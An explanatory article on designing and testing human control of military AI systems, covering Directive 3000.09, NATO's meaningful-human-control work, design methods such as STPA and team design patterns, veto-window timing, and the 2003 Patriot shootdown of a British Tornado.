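# Designing and testing human control of military AI with the people who use it

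## What it means for a person to control a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, to rank them and, in some weapons, to attack them. Governments that buy these systems often promise that people will stay in control, but engineers must still decide what to show on the operator's screen, how long the machine should wait for an answer, and what it should do when the radio link drops. Those details are control features, meaning specific parts of a system or procedure that let a person understand, limit, stop or correct the machine. That person is usually the operator, who supervises or uses the system during a mission. Analysts and commanders who rely on the system's output depend on the same features, and the term "end-users" covers all three groups.

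The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes two broad groups of weapon systems, autonomous and semi-autonomous. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile-defence battery running in automatic mode is autonomous even if an officer sits beside it with the power to override it. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, because the pilot chose that aircraft. A person who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has also selected a target, but if the person sends a weapon to look for any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects the target.

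A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the decision formally to a person. It might combine drone video with intercepted signals to produce a ranked list of buildings for an analyst to review. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that neither group has a universally accepted definition. The boundary between them matters less in practice than in law, because an analyst who accepts every item on a list after a glance may contribute no more judgment than the officer beside the battery.

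Control over an attack usually takes one of two forms. Under approval control, the system attacks only if a person approves, while under veto control, it attacks unless a person stops it in time. People in the field often call these having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop", and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) matches the Pentagon's levels of autonomy to these phrases. If the operator doesn't respond because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off, the system will not attack under approval control but will under veto control. Veto control therefore depends on the veto window, the time between alerting the operator and the last moment at which a stop command still works.

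Approval control is often safer for the people a weapon might hit, but a crew that must approve every interception may lose its ship to a missile that arrives while someone is reading the screen. The United States has never made approval a general rule. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does.

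### The control loop and how it breaks

Control over a running system works as a loop. The system reports what it has detected and what it is about to do. The operator interprets the report, decides, and gives a command. The system responds and reports again, so the operator can see whether the command worked.

In a hypothetical case, a gun battery under veto control guards an airfield against drones. An object appears at the edge of radar range. The software classifies it as hostile, the screen shows a red symbol and a countdown, and an officer has until the countdown ends to press stop. Although a person supervises every shot, any part of this control loop can fail.

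The display may give the officer too little information. If a red symbol looks the same whether the classification rests on one weak radar return or on radar, camera and transponder data that all agree, the officer has no reason to doubt the weaker classification. Even with good data, the officer may misunderstand the situation, for instance by believing that the battery is waiting for approval when a colleague on the previous shift switched it to automatic. The officer may also make a bad decision because six symbols appeared at once, or because of automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

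Even if the officer gets all of that right and recognises a friendly aircraft, the console may offer only one switch, which shuts down the whole battery, while real drones are also approaching. Or the console may have the right switch, but a jammed link may block the order or delay it until after the battery has fired. The last report, which shows whether the order worked, can also fail. If the red symbol stays on screen for a few seconds after the officer presses stop, the officer cannot tell whether the command failed or the display is slow. The officer may then press again, which on a badly designed console restarts the engagement.

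An investigator who arrived afterwards would find a trained officer at the right post with a working stop button, so the battery would pass any check that only required a human to be present.

The Pentagon defines failure more broadly, including human error and faulty human-machine interaction as well as malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Developers therefore have to reduce the chance that an operator misreads the screen as well as the chance that a sensor breaks. The Pentagon defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

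### Three parts of human agency

The AutoPractices research project, led from the University of Southern Denmark, defines human agency as a capacity with three parts, which closely follow the loop. A person must be able to understand and reasonably foresee what the system does, and with what effects, in the relevant context. They must also be able to deliberate and decide on a suitable action in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used.

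The definition requires every part, so a person who lacks any one of them lacks agency in this sense. The three officers held the same post and the same formal authority, but each lacked one part. The officer who saw a misleading symbol could not understand the situation, the one facing six symbols could not deliberate, and the one with the jammed link could not act to any effect.

The definition's requirement to foresee is harder to meet than its requirement to monitor, because the operator has to know what the machine will do next and what will happen if nobody intervenes. The phrase "in a relevant context" matters because an operator who learned how a system behaves on a desert test range may not understand it over a town. "In a timely manner" means that the quality of a decision depends partly on whether it is made in time.

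A control feature must therefore supply at least one of the three capacities under the conditions of actual use, and its value depends on whether something else supplies the other two. A stop button gives the operator an effect on the system, but it is worthless to someone who does not know that there is anything to stop. If reading a display of the software's confidence in its classification takes longer than the veto window, the display cannot give the operator the understanding it was designed to provide in time to act. Designers who test such features one at a time can get good results for each and still field a system that nobody controls.

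The same reasoning applies to decision-support systems, though the features differ. To act effectively, an analyst with a list of suggested targets must be able to reject an item, ask for the evidence behind it, and correct the underlying record. If the analyst can only reject the item, the same mistake may return the next day.

The project distinguishes a high quality of agency from agency in name only, and it warns that some current practices appear to lead people, unintentionally, to accept a diminished form of agency.

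### Meaningful human control

The best-known phrase in the debate is "meaningful human control", the demand that people have enough information, time and power over a system to be responsible for what it does. The idea appeals for moral and legal reasons. Someone should answer for an attack, and it is hard to hold people responsible for events they could neither foresee nor prevent.

Critics object that "enough" and "meaningful" are not measurable. One contractor could build a console that allows two seconds for a veto, another could allow two minutes, and both could truthfully call the result meaningful human control. A tester would have no standard to measure either console against. Governments do not agree on the wording either. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares several versions. The United States refers to human judgment. A British defence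 publication of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British framework refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. Much of this wording depends on what counts as "appropriate".

A decent argument for the vagueness is that a torpedo in an empty stretch of ocean, a battery facing a salvo of missiles and a drone over a crowded street need different amounts of supervision, so any single figure would be too strict for one and too loose for another. That is a good reason to keep numbers out of a treaty, but it does not help much with a particular weapon on a particular mission, where someone has to choose a number and a programmer will do so if the policy does not specify one.

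### Directive 3000.09 as an engineering specification

The American directive also opens with a vague phrase. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the glossary, which defines terms such as "operating state", doesn't define that phrase. Later parts of the directive are specific enough to design from.

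Its most useful clause requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area, and other relevant constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. An engineer can derive design requirements from this clause. The operator needs a way to enter the limits before launch. The weapon needs a clock, a reliable estimate of its own position, and a fixed response for when it reaches a limit. It also needs a channel for referring the decision back to a person. If no channel exists, it must end the engagement.

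The clauses on the interface require controls that trained operators can readily understand, for example controls that show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. This requirement applies directly to the case of the officer who thought the battery was waiting for approval. The clauses also require transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

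The definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon also requires that operators be able to intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". A stop command sent through the same software that has crashed would not meet this requirement.

Senior officials check many of these points twice. They review the design before formal development. Before the weapon is fielded, or made available for operational use, they must verify that the interfaces, training and doctrine have been shown to work, and that developers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

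The directive doesn't quantify its requirements. It sets no minimum veto window and no limit on how many engagements one operator may supervise. It uses the phrase "readily understandable" without specifying what share of operators must understand or how many hours of training they should have. The Pentagon seems to have known that this work remained, since the directive instructs senior technology officials to have "concrete, testable requirements" written.

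Its design rules also apply only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including functions such as cueing and prioritising targets when these are part of a weapon. On a plain reading, this excludes free-standing decision-support software that gives a person a list of targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would close this gap by treating the software chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right.

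The senior review also has exceptions. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt, as long as their targets are objects rather than people. The design rules still apply to these weapons, but the exemption covers the cases in which an operator has the least time to think. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, a power that Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. The organisation also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019, under the 2012 version of the policy, that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. More recently, Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes a congressional watchdog's finding from October that AI projects, including weapons, do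 not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own guidelines.

The 2023 text may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the order worried Democrats in Congress, who feared that the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input. Days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Passing the bill would make the phrase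 harder to drop, but it would not make human judgment easier to measure.

The presidential memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This definition seems weak compared with the three parts of human agency, because it includes neither foresight nor time to deliberate. An operator who watched a weapon hit the wrong building and then stopped the next shot would arguably satisfy it.

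The military is moving ahead with fielding before the definitions are settled. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a November 30 memo Vincent obtained. It sets October 1, 2027 as the date by which a new headquarters for the military's drone efforts should reach initial operational capability. The milestones Vincent lists cover a commander, career fields for robotics and powers to buy equipment.

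### Where international talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Midway through the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on November 20, 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a bulletin from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The convention's 128 states parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia. Government experts will keep drafting rules until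 2028, and the conference left it to them to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026, in Japanese).

### What counts as evidence

For design purposes, a control feature is evidence-based when it has a stated purpose, a measurable requirement, and a test that it could fail. "The interface shall be intuitive" suggests a purpose but sets no measurable requirement, so no test result could show that an interface fails to meet it.

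A better display than the lingering red symbol would show the operator whether a stop command took effect. A requirement might be that, within three seconds of pressing stop, at least 95 of 100 trained operators can state correctly whether the weapon is still engaging, with the radio link degraded as it would be under jamming. Both figures are invented, and a real programme would have to justify them from the speed of the weapon and the harm a mistake would cause. The test would put people like the future operators at the console and include some trials in which the stop command silently fails. If operators in those trials report that the weapon has stopped, the display has failed, even if they say they like it.

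## From a general demand for human control to a list of features

The requirement for a stop display covers one feature of one console. A design team that starts from "people must stay in control" has to find all the features a system needs and justify each one to a buyer. Researchers have proposed several methods for this. Some start from the properties of good control, some from the division of work between people and machines, and one from a single command and the ways it can go wrong.

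### NATO's six dimensions and the bow-tie

A NATO research group, HFM-330, spent four years on the problem. In its working description, people have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system so that it has a desired effect or avoids an undesired one. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British government scientists Boardman and McNeish, describes how the group turned this description into sample requirements.

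The group built on six dimensions from an earlier NATO team. A person needs freedom to choose among the available actions, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide and act, an accurate understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system's state, and the ability to predict its behaviour. This list is more detailed than the three parts of human agency, and the detail is useful. For example, the officer at the airfield who thought the battery was waiting for approval needed a mode indicator rather than a better radar picture.

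For each dimension, the group drafted sample requirements in the language of engineering contracts. One requires a system to give trained people sufficient time to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, decide, and act. The group put "sufficient time" in square brackets, and each project has to replace the bracket with a measurable value and add an acceptance test. Most of the other samples contain similar brackets, so a buyer who copies them will know what to measure but not what result is good enough to pass. The most concrete sample requires that people can restrict the system's effects, for example by time, area or permitted action, much like the American directive's clause on limits.

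The group's full report, NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), sorts control by when people exercise it, who exercises it, and whether it is direct or indirect. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the report offers 17 possible approaches in areas that include technical design, situational awareness and training. The group concluded that control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations, and needs attention throughout a system's life.

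The "bow-tie model" in the report depicts that arrangement. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) places meaningful human control at the centre of a map that links the small loop between one person and one machine to organisations, societies and the global environment. (Safety engineers also use "bow-tie" for an unrelated diagram that runs from the causes of an accident to its consequences.) The model distinguishes effective control from meaningful control. A drug dealer may control an attack dog very effectively, but the paper's example of meaningful control is a police officer with a well-selected and well-trained dog.

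For a ship's gun, the map would lead designers to consider the people who write the rules for automatic fire and the other ships whose data the gun relies on, as well as the console. The map is a good way to find everyone with influence over a system, but it helps less with designing the console itself, because it doesn't show details such as how long a countdown should run.

### What twelve experts meant by control

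Filling in NATO's brackets requires people from several professions, who may use the same words to mean different things. Dutch and Australian researchers examined this in a 2025 study. They used the repertory grid, an interview technique the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s to bring out the distinctions a person uses to make sense of a subject.

Twelve experts were each interviewed for about two hours: four in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one from the military. Every expert considered the same eight systems, among them an ordinary car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a munition that searches for radars, a small drone that kills people it recognises by face, and software that spreads propaganda. The interviewer picked three systems and asked which two were alike in terms of control and how the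 third differed. An expert might answer that people control the car and the Reaper continuously but control the face-recognising drone only before launch. Each answer gave a scale, in this case from continuous to prior control, and the expert rated all eight systems on it from 1 to 5.

The experts came up with 156 scales. The researchers grouped 111 of them by hand under 17 shared headings. The most common were autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control, and embodiment (whether the system has a physical body). Another 26 scales were unique to one expert. No heading turned up in all twelve interviews. The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of experts by dividing what both had mentioned by everything that either had mentioned. The average was 0.18, which is about what two experts would score if they each named ten headings and had three in common.

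Experts sometimes applied the same heading differently. Their ratings diverged most on team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training. They also disagreed about ethics. Some considered the face-recognising drone highly immoral because its recognition was unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the radar-seeking munition.

The researchers turned the shared headings into a design map with three layers: six functional requirements that come from the mission or its stakeholders, six design requirements that engineers set, and three requirements that follow from the engineers' choices. Lines between the layers mark dependencies. For example, a mission that must stay hidden limits radio transmissions. This pushes designers towards more autonomy, which changes how much the operator has to know from moment to moment.

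The low overlap comes partly from the method, because the interviewers wanted people to use their own words. The researchers also knew of no other repertory grid study with the same measure to compare it with. Only one of the twelve experts came from the military, which is a bigger weakness for design. The map also lists choices without giving values for them. A team can use it to check that somebody has decided when control takes place, but not whether an operator could cope with that decision.

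### Dividing the work on an invented ship

The remaining methods are easier to compare using a single example. Suppose a warship carries a gun that defends it against small drones. Radar and cameras feed software that tracks every object nearby, classifies it, and proposes engagements to one operator. The gun is under veto control, with a countdown for each proposal. Because the gun fires in bursts, the operator can also stop an engagement that has already begun. The ship's helicopter comes and goes, and fishing boats work in the same waters.

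Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, approach such a case with team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines can share a task. Designers start with mission scenarios that include things that could go wrong and have the morally sensitive decisions marked. They then sketch different ways to divide the work and compare what each would require of the people, the machine and the setting. They finish with a chosen pattern and a list of those requirements.

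Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns:

| Pattern | How people control the machine | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One operator gives instructions during the task | Awareness of the current situation | Small reconnaissance drone |
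| Distributed real-time | A team shares control during the task | Awareness spread across the team | Reaper drone |
| Prior | People give precise instructions beforehand | Ability to foresee what the machine will meet | Harpy, a munition that searches for a radar for two hours |
| Goal-based | People set a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | Fictional drones that hunt people by face |
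| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate as they go | Justified trust, built up over time | Two soldiers and two robots searching a house |

In the table, Van Diggelen and colleagues judge the face-hunting drones insufficiently controllable. They think an operator probably could not predict how such a drone would treat bystanders, lookalikes or a half-hidden face. They also consider control through human-machine teaming not yet feasible.

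The ship as described uses real-time control by one person. Adding a second operator would make control distributed, which would divide the work but require the two to share what they know. Alternatively, the captain could mark a no-fire corridor along the helicopter's route before it takes off. The operator would then have one less thing to notice within a few seconds, but somebody would have to foresee where the helicopter might go. Designers should probably combine both measures.

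Van Diggelen and colleagues count 27 possible combinations of what people control, when they control it and who does so, and they concede that their choice of five may seem somewhat arbitrary. They advise having a compelling reason before moving down the table, because the later patterns need more sophisticated technology and make it harder to hold someone responsible. Fast attacks, poor communications, the need for radio silence and large numbers of machines are reasons to move down, while unpredictable and risky surroundings are a reason not to.

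*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier set of ten patterns, which deal with who handles the morally sensitive part of a task. In one, a machine does the routine work while a person watches and takes over when something sensitive comes up. In another, the machine detects the sensitive moment and hands the decision to a person. With the second pattern, the ship's operator would not have to watch every track, but would depend on software to detect that a fishing boat lay behind the target.

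The same researchers put eight soldiers through a virtual-reality mission that used a treadmill. After an explosion in a block of flats, teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots had to rescue victims and gather intelligence on possible attackers. Several soldiers said that control mattered to them, but not enough to justify the extra workload of approving many of the robots' actions, so the researchers added a requirement to limit the communication load. Soldiers also said that they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The designers had not yet committed to specific patterns, so the trial could not test whether one pattern works better than another. But feedback from a few users quickly changed the list of requirements, which is a good reason to involve operators early.

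### Interdependence analysis

A pattern gives the broad division of labour. Interdependence analysis is more detailed and covers individual tasks and the help that people and machines need from each other to do them. Matthew Johnson and colleagues presented the analysis in 2014 as part of a method called coactive design.

The analyst needs a list of the tasks in a mission and a realistic account of what each person and machine can do. The analyst breaks every task into smaller steps and rates whether each person or machine can do a step alone, can do it but not reliably, can contribute only with help, or cannot do it at all. The analyst also rates whether another person or machine could help. Wherever one depends on another, the analyst asks what each must be able to observe and predict about the other, and how each must be able to direct the other's behaviour. The answers become requirements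 for the interface and the software.

On the ship, the software can classify twenty objects at once but sometimes gets one wrong. The operator cannot follow that many but can recognise a helicopter on camera. To catch the software's errors, the operator must be able to observe the camera image and the evidence behind the classification, and to predict which track the software will propose next. To direct the software, the operator needs both a stop button and a way to relabel the track as friendly.

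The same questions apply to the software's side of the interaction with the operator. The software must detect whether anyone is at the console, estimate how long the operator will need for the proposals already on screen, and draw attention to the most urgent one. Designers could easily miss these features if they think of control only as something a person does to a machine.

Interdependence analysis is good at finding the information and controls a task requires, but weaker at finding failures. For example, the table could show that the operator needs a stop command but not that the command is useless if it arrives half a second late.

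### STPA and the command to stop

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, begins with the accidents a design must prevent. It belongs to system safety, a field that has dealt with accidents in software-dependent systems for decades. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states the field's core assumption that technical choices about a model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe, so the analysis has to include the people and institutions around it. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, treats safety as a control problem and accidents as the result of inadequate control.

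The analysis requires a description of the system and people who know how it works. Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses. For the ship, the losses are the death of people who are not attacking it, damage to the ship, and harm to its crew. One hazard is that the gun fires at a friendly or civilian aircraft, or with a boat in the line of fire. The other is that a hostile drone gets close enough to strike without the gun engaging it. Analysts need to write down both, because a team that listed only the first would design a stop button that is very easy to press, and might never ask what happens when someone presses it by mistake.

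Next the analysts draw the control loop. The captain sets the gun's mode and the rules for using it. The operator sends commands through the console to the software, which aims and fires the gun. Radar and cameras send data back through the software to the operator's screen. The drawing shows every path where a command or report can get lost.

The analysts then take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for the wrong length of time. For "stop engagement", this produces at least six cases:

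- The operator gives no stop command when the target is the ship's helicopter.
- The operator stops the engagement of a real attacker.
- The operator means to stop one engagement but stops another, because two symbols overlap on the screen.
- The stop command reaches the gun after it has fired.
- The stop command comes too early. The operator presses stop as soon as a suspicious symbol appears, the software discards the command because there is no engagement to cancel yet, and the countdown begins a second later, when the operator is looking elsewhere.
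- The stop lasts for the wrong time. It may lapse while the helicopter is still in range, or a general hold on firing may stay in force after the helicopter has landed.

Without a prompt, a design team could overlook the early stop, since people usually worry about commands that come too late.

In the last step, analysts work out how each case could come about, including cases in which the operator does everything right. The stop command could lapse, for example, because the tracking software identifies each object by a number. If the radar loses the helicopter behind a squall and finds it again, the software may treat it as a new object with a new number. If the designers tied the stop command to the old number, the command no longer applies. The software then proposes the engagement again, although no component has broken and the operator made the right decision the first time.

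One remedy would be to let a new track inherit the stop if it appears where the old one should be. But a hostile drone flying close to the helicopter could then inherit the stop too, so the analysts have to ask the same questions about the new rule, as often happens in STPA.

The output is a set of constraints that designers can turn into requirements. The numbers below are invented, and designers would need to calculate the length of the countdown from the delays of the operator, the network and the gun.

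| Hazard | Control feature | Measurable requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun fires at the ship's helicopter because the operator trusts a wrong label | Proposal shows which sensors agree and any friendly transponder reply | Operators stop at least 95% of engagements in which the transponder contradicts the label | Simulated raids with friendly aircraft added without warning |
| Gun fires after the operator presses stop | Countdown ends at the last moment when a stop still works | Gun holds fire in all of 1,000 runs with a stop before zero | Automated runs with a heavily loaded network |
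| Software discards an early stop | Console accepts a stop on any track, before or after a proposal | No countdown begins on a stopped track in 1,000 runs | Automated stops at random moments around the start of a proposal |
| Gun engages a stopped aircraft under a new track number | New track inherits the stop if it fits the old one's path | No second engagement without a new decision in 500 runs | Replayed radar data with deliberate gaps |
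| Drone gets through because a general hold is still on | Screen shows the hold and how long it has lasted | Operators report the gun's status correctly in 95% of checks | Testers freeze the simulation at random and ask |

A thousand independent runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% in conditions like those in the test. The table is also missing rows for the overlapping symbols and the fishing boats.

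### Whether the methods produce better control

Two teams analysing this ship separately would probably not write the same table. The closest evidence is the repertory grid study, in which twelve specialists looking at identical systems mostly picked out different things. Those specialists were describing what they noticed, though, without a fixed procedure for deriving requirements. STPA should make analysts' results more alike, because it prompts all of them to consider a late stop and an early one. But the prompts do not supply knowledge of the system. Only someone who knows that tracking software renumbers objects will find the lapsed stop, and the team may not include such a person.

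The list of features also depends on the method. The team design patterns led to the no-fire corridor, interdependence analysis to the relabelling control, and STPA to the early stop. A skilled analyst could have arrived at any of these with a different method, but a programme that uses only one is likely to miss something. Combining methods takes more time, and the quickest sensible combination may be to choose a pattern first and then run STPA on the few commands that can kill someone or leave the ship undefended.

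A fair way to test the reliability of these schemes would be to give several teams the same specification and count how many requirements they share. Neither Boardman and McNeish nor van Diggelen and colleagues report doing this.

There is little evidence that any of the methods gives operators better control. Johnson's group used coactive design in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and finished first of 26 teams operating simulated robots in disaster-response tasks. The result is encouraging, but the group also had its own engineers, software and practice, so nobody can say how much coactive design contributed. Leveson reports that an early application of STPA to the US missile defence system uncovered so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that fixing them delayed deployment and testing by six months. If so, STPA found dangerous flaws that earlier work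 had missed, but this doesn't show that operators ended up with more time or a better understanding of the system.

An experiment could test whether these methods produce better consoles. One group of designers would build a console for the invented ship from an STPA table, another would use interdependence analysis, and a third would use its usual method, all with the same budget. Naval operators who had seen none of the consoles before would then face the same simulated raids on each, and the researchers would count the friendly aircraft shot at, the drones that got through, and the stop commands that came too late. Until someone runs such a comparison, the best reason to use the methods is that they leave a written record linking each hazard to a test, and a navy can refuse a console that fails the test.

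## How much time an operator needs to stop an engagement

Under veto control, as with the countdown on the ship's gun, the operator has to notice the alert, understand what the machine is about to do, decide whether that is wrong, and press stop. The command then has to cross the link, and the weapon has to abort. These steps make up the operator's time budget, and a veto works only if all of them fit inside the veto window.

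The countdown on the operator's screen has to allow for the time it takes to send the abort command over the link and the time the system takes to carry it out. If these take one second in total, the countdown should reach zero one second before the window for stopping the engagement closes.

### A drone approaching a base

Suppose a base defends itself against drones with small interceptor missiles that nobody can call back after launch. The radar detects an intruder at 3 km, and the interceptor must hit it at least 500 m from the base. The software takes 10 seconds to classify the object and then alerts the operator. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach its target.

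An intruder flying at 50 m/s (180 km/h) takes 50 seconds to cover the 2,500 m between those two distances. Subtracting 10 seconds for classification and 5 for the interceptor's flight leaves a veto window of 35 seconds. At 250 m/s, the intruder covers the same distance in 10 seconds, which leaves no window. The software finishes classifying the intruder just as it reaches the 500 m line, so the base would miss its deadline even with no human involved.

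| Speed of intruder | Time from 3 km to 500 m | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 50 s | 35 s |
| 100 m/s | 25 s | 10 s |
| 125 m/s | 20 s | 5 s |
| 150 m/s | 16.7 s | 1.7 s |
| 250 m/s | 10 s | None |

Suppose a typical operator takes 2 seconds to notice the alert, 4 to understand it, 2 to decide and 1 to press stop, and that the link and the abort take another second. With these invented figures, stopping the engagement takes 10 seconds. The operator would have 25 seconds to spare against the slowest drone in the table, none at 100 m/s, and would be 5 seconds late at 125 m/s.

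Designers also need to know how long slow operators take, including tired ones at the end of a shift, and to design for that time rather than a typical one. If half of all operators need more than 10 seconds, half will be late at 100 m/s. Designers should time the whole sequence in one test, because a person who notices an alert late may hurry the decision, and separate tests of each step would not show that.

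Designers can give the operator more time, but extra detection range helps less against faster drones. An extra kilometre adds 20 seconds at 50 m/s and only 4 seconds at 250 m/s. To give the operator even 5 seconds against the fastest drone, the radar would have to detect it at 5.5 km. Faster classification also helps, though a label produced in 5 seconds may rest on less data than one that takes 10. A simpler option is to show the operator the track while the software is still classifying it. At 125 m/s, showing it halfway through classification would double the operator's viewing time from 5 seconds to 10. An interceptor that can abort in flight would add almost 5 seconds more, because a stop command would work until just before impact.

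Switching to approval control would not give the operator any more time. It would only mean that a late answer let the drone through.

### The chance that a wrong action is stopped

Even an operator with plenty of time may not see that anything is wrong. The chance of stopping a wrong action is the chance that the operator judges it wrong, multiplied by the chance that the stop command arrives in time if they do.

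Suppose a test presents operators with 100 wrong engagements. They judge 80 of them to be wrong, sometimes too late, and the stop command arrives in time in 90% of those 80 cases. The operators therefore stop 72 engagements, and the other 28 go ahead.

The words "given that judgement" matter because doubtful cases take longer. If a test team told operators to press stop when they heard a tone, it might find that 99% of commands arrive in time. Multiplying 80% by 99% would then suggest that operators stop 79 of the 100 wrong engagements, 7 more than they really do. The tone test measures how fast people can press a button, but in a real engagement they may first have to compare a camera image with a label that contradicts it.

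Even if a longer window let every command arrive in time, the operators would stop only 80 of the 100 wrong engagements, up from 72. To stop any of the other 20, they would need a reason to doubt the machine, and more time would help them find one only if they had something to look up or someone to ask. Testers also need to count the correct engagements that operators stop, because an operator who vetoed everything would score 100% and leave the base undefended.

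### The Patriot and the Tornado

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. The crew must approve each engagement in semi-automatic mode and can veto an engagement in automatic mode. Crews can also abort a missile in flight.

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado, which had just begun its descent, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the coded signal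 that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

By this account the crew chose to fire, so the Tornado's loss was not strictly a failed veto. But like an operator with a stop button, the crew had to notice a label, work out whether it was right, and act before a deadline.

Sources disagree on how long the crew had. The British inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, put it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds. Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries, but the figure appears in a passage about how quickly crews must deal with ballistic missiles, and the paper doesn't explain how it was measured. The two figures may cover different intervals, such as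 the time since the track appeared and the time since the software labelled it a missile. The British figure seems more reliable because it comes from an investigation of this one event. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) also uses it.

Even if the crew did have a minute, it had few ways to check what it was tracking. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. One of the two sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft were using had not been loaded. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just those that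 Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent happened to match them.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. Extra seconds can therefore help even when the operator learns nothing from them, because the sensors keep collecting data. This is a reason to delay an attack whenever doing so doesn't put the defended site at too much risk.

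The display gave the operators little reason to wait. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons, and in this case the icon stood for a missile aimed at the operators. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's displays, software and operating rules a poor match for the war. They suited a heavy missile attack, in which the crew can assume that most tracks are hostile. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mislabelled one sortie in 4,000, it would have produced about ten false alarms, more than the number of real missiles.

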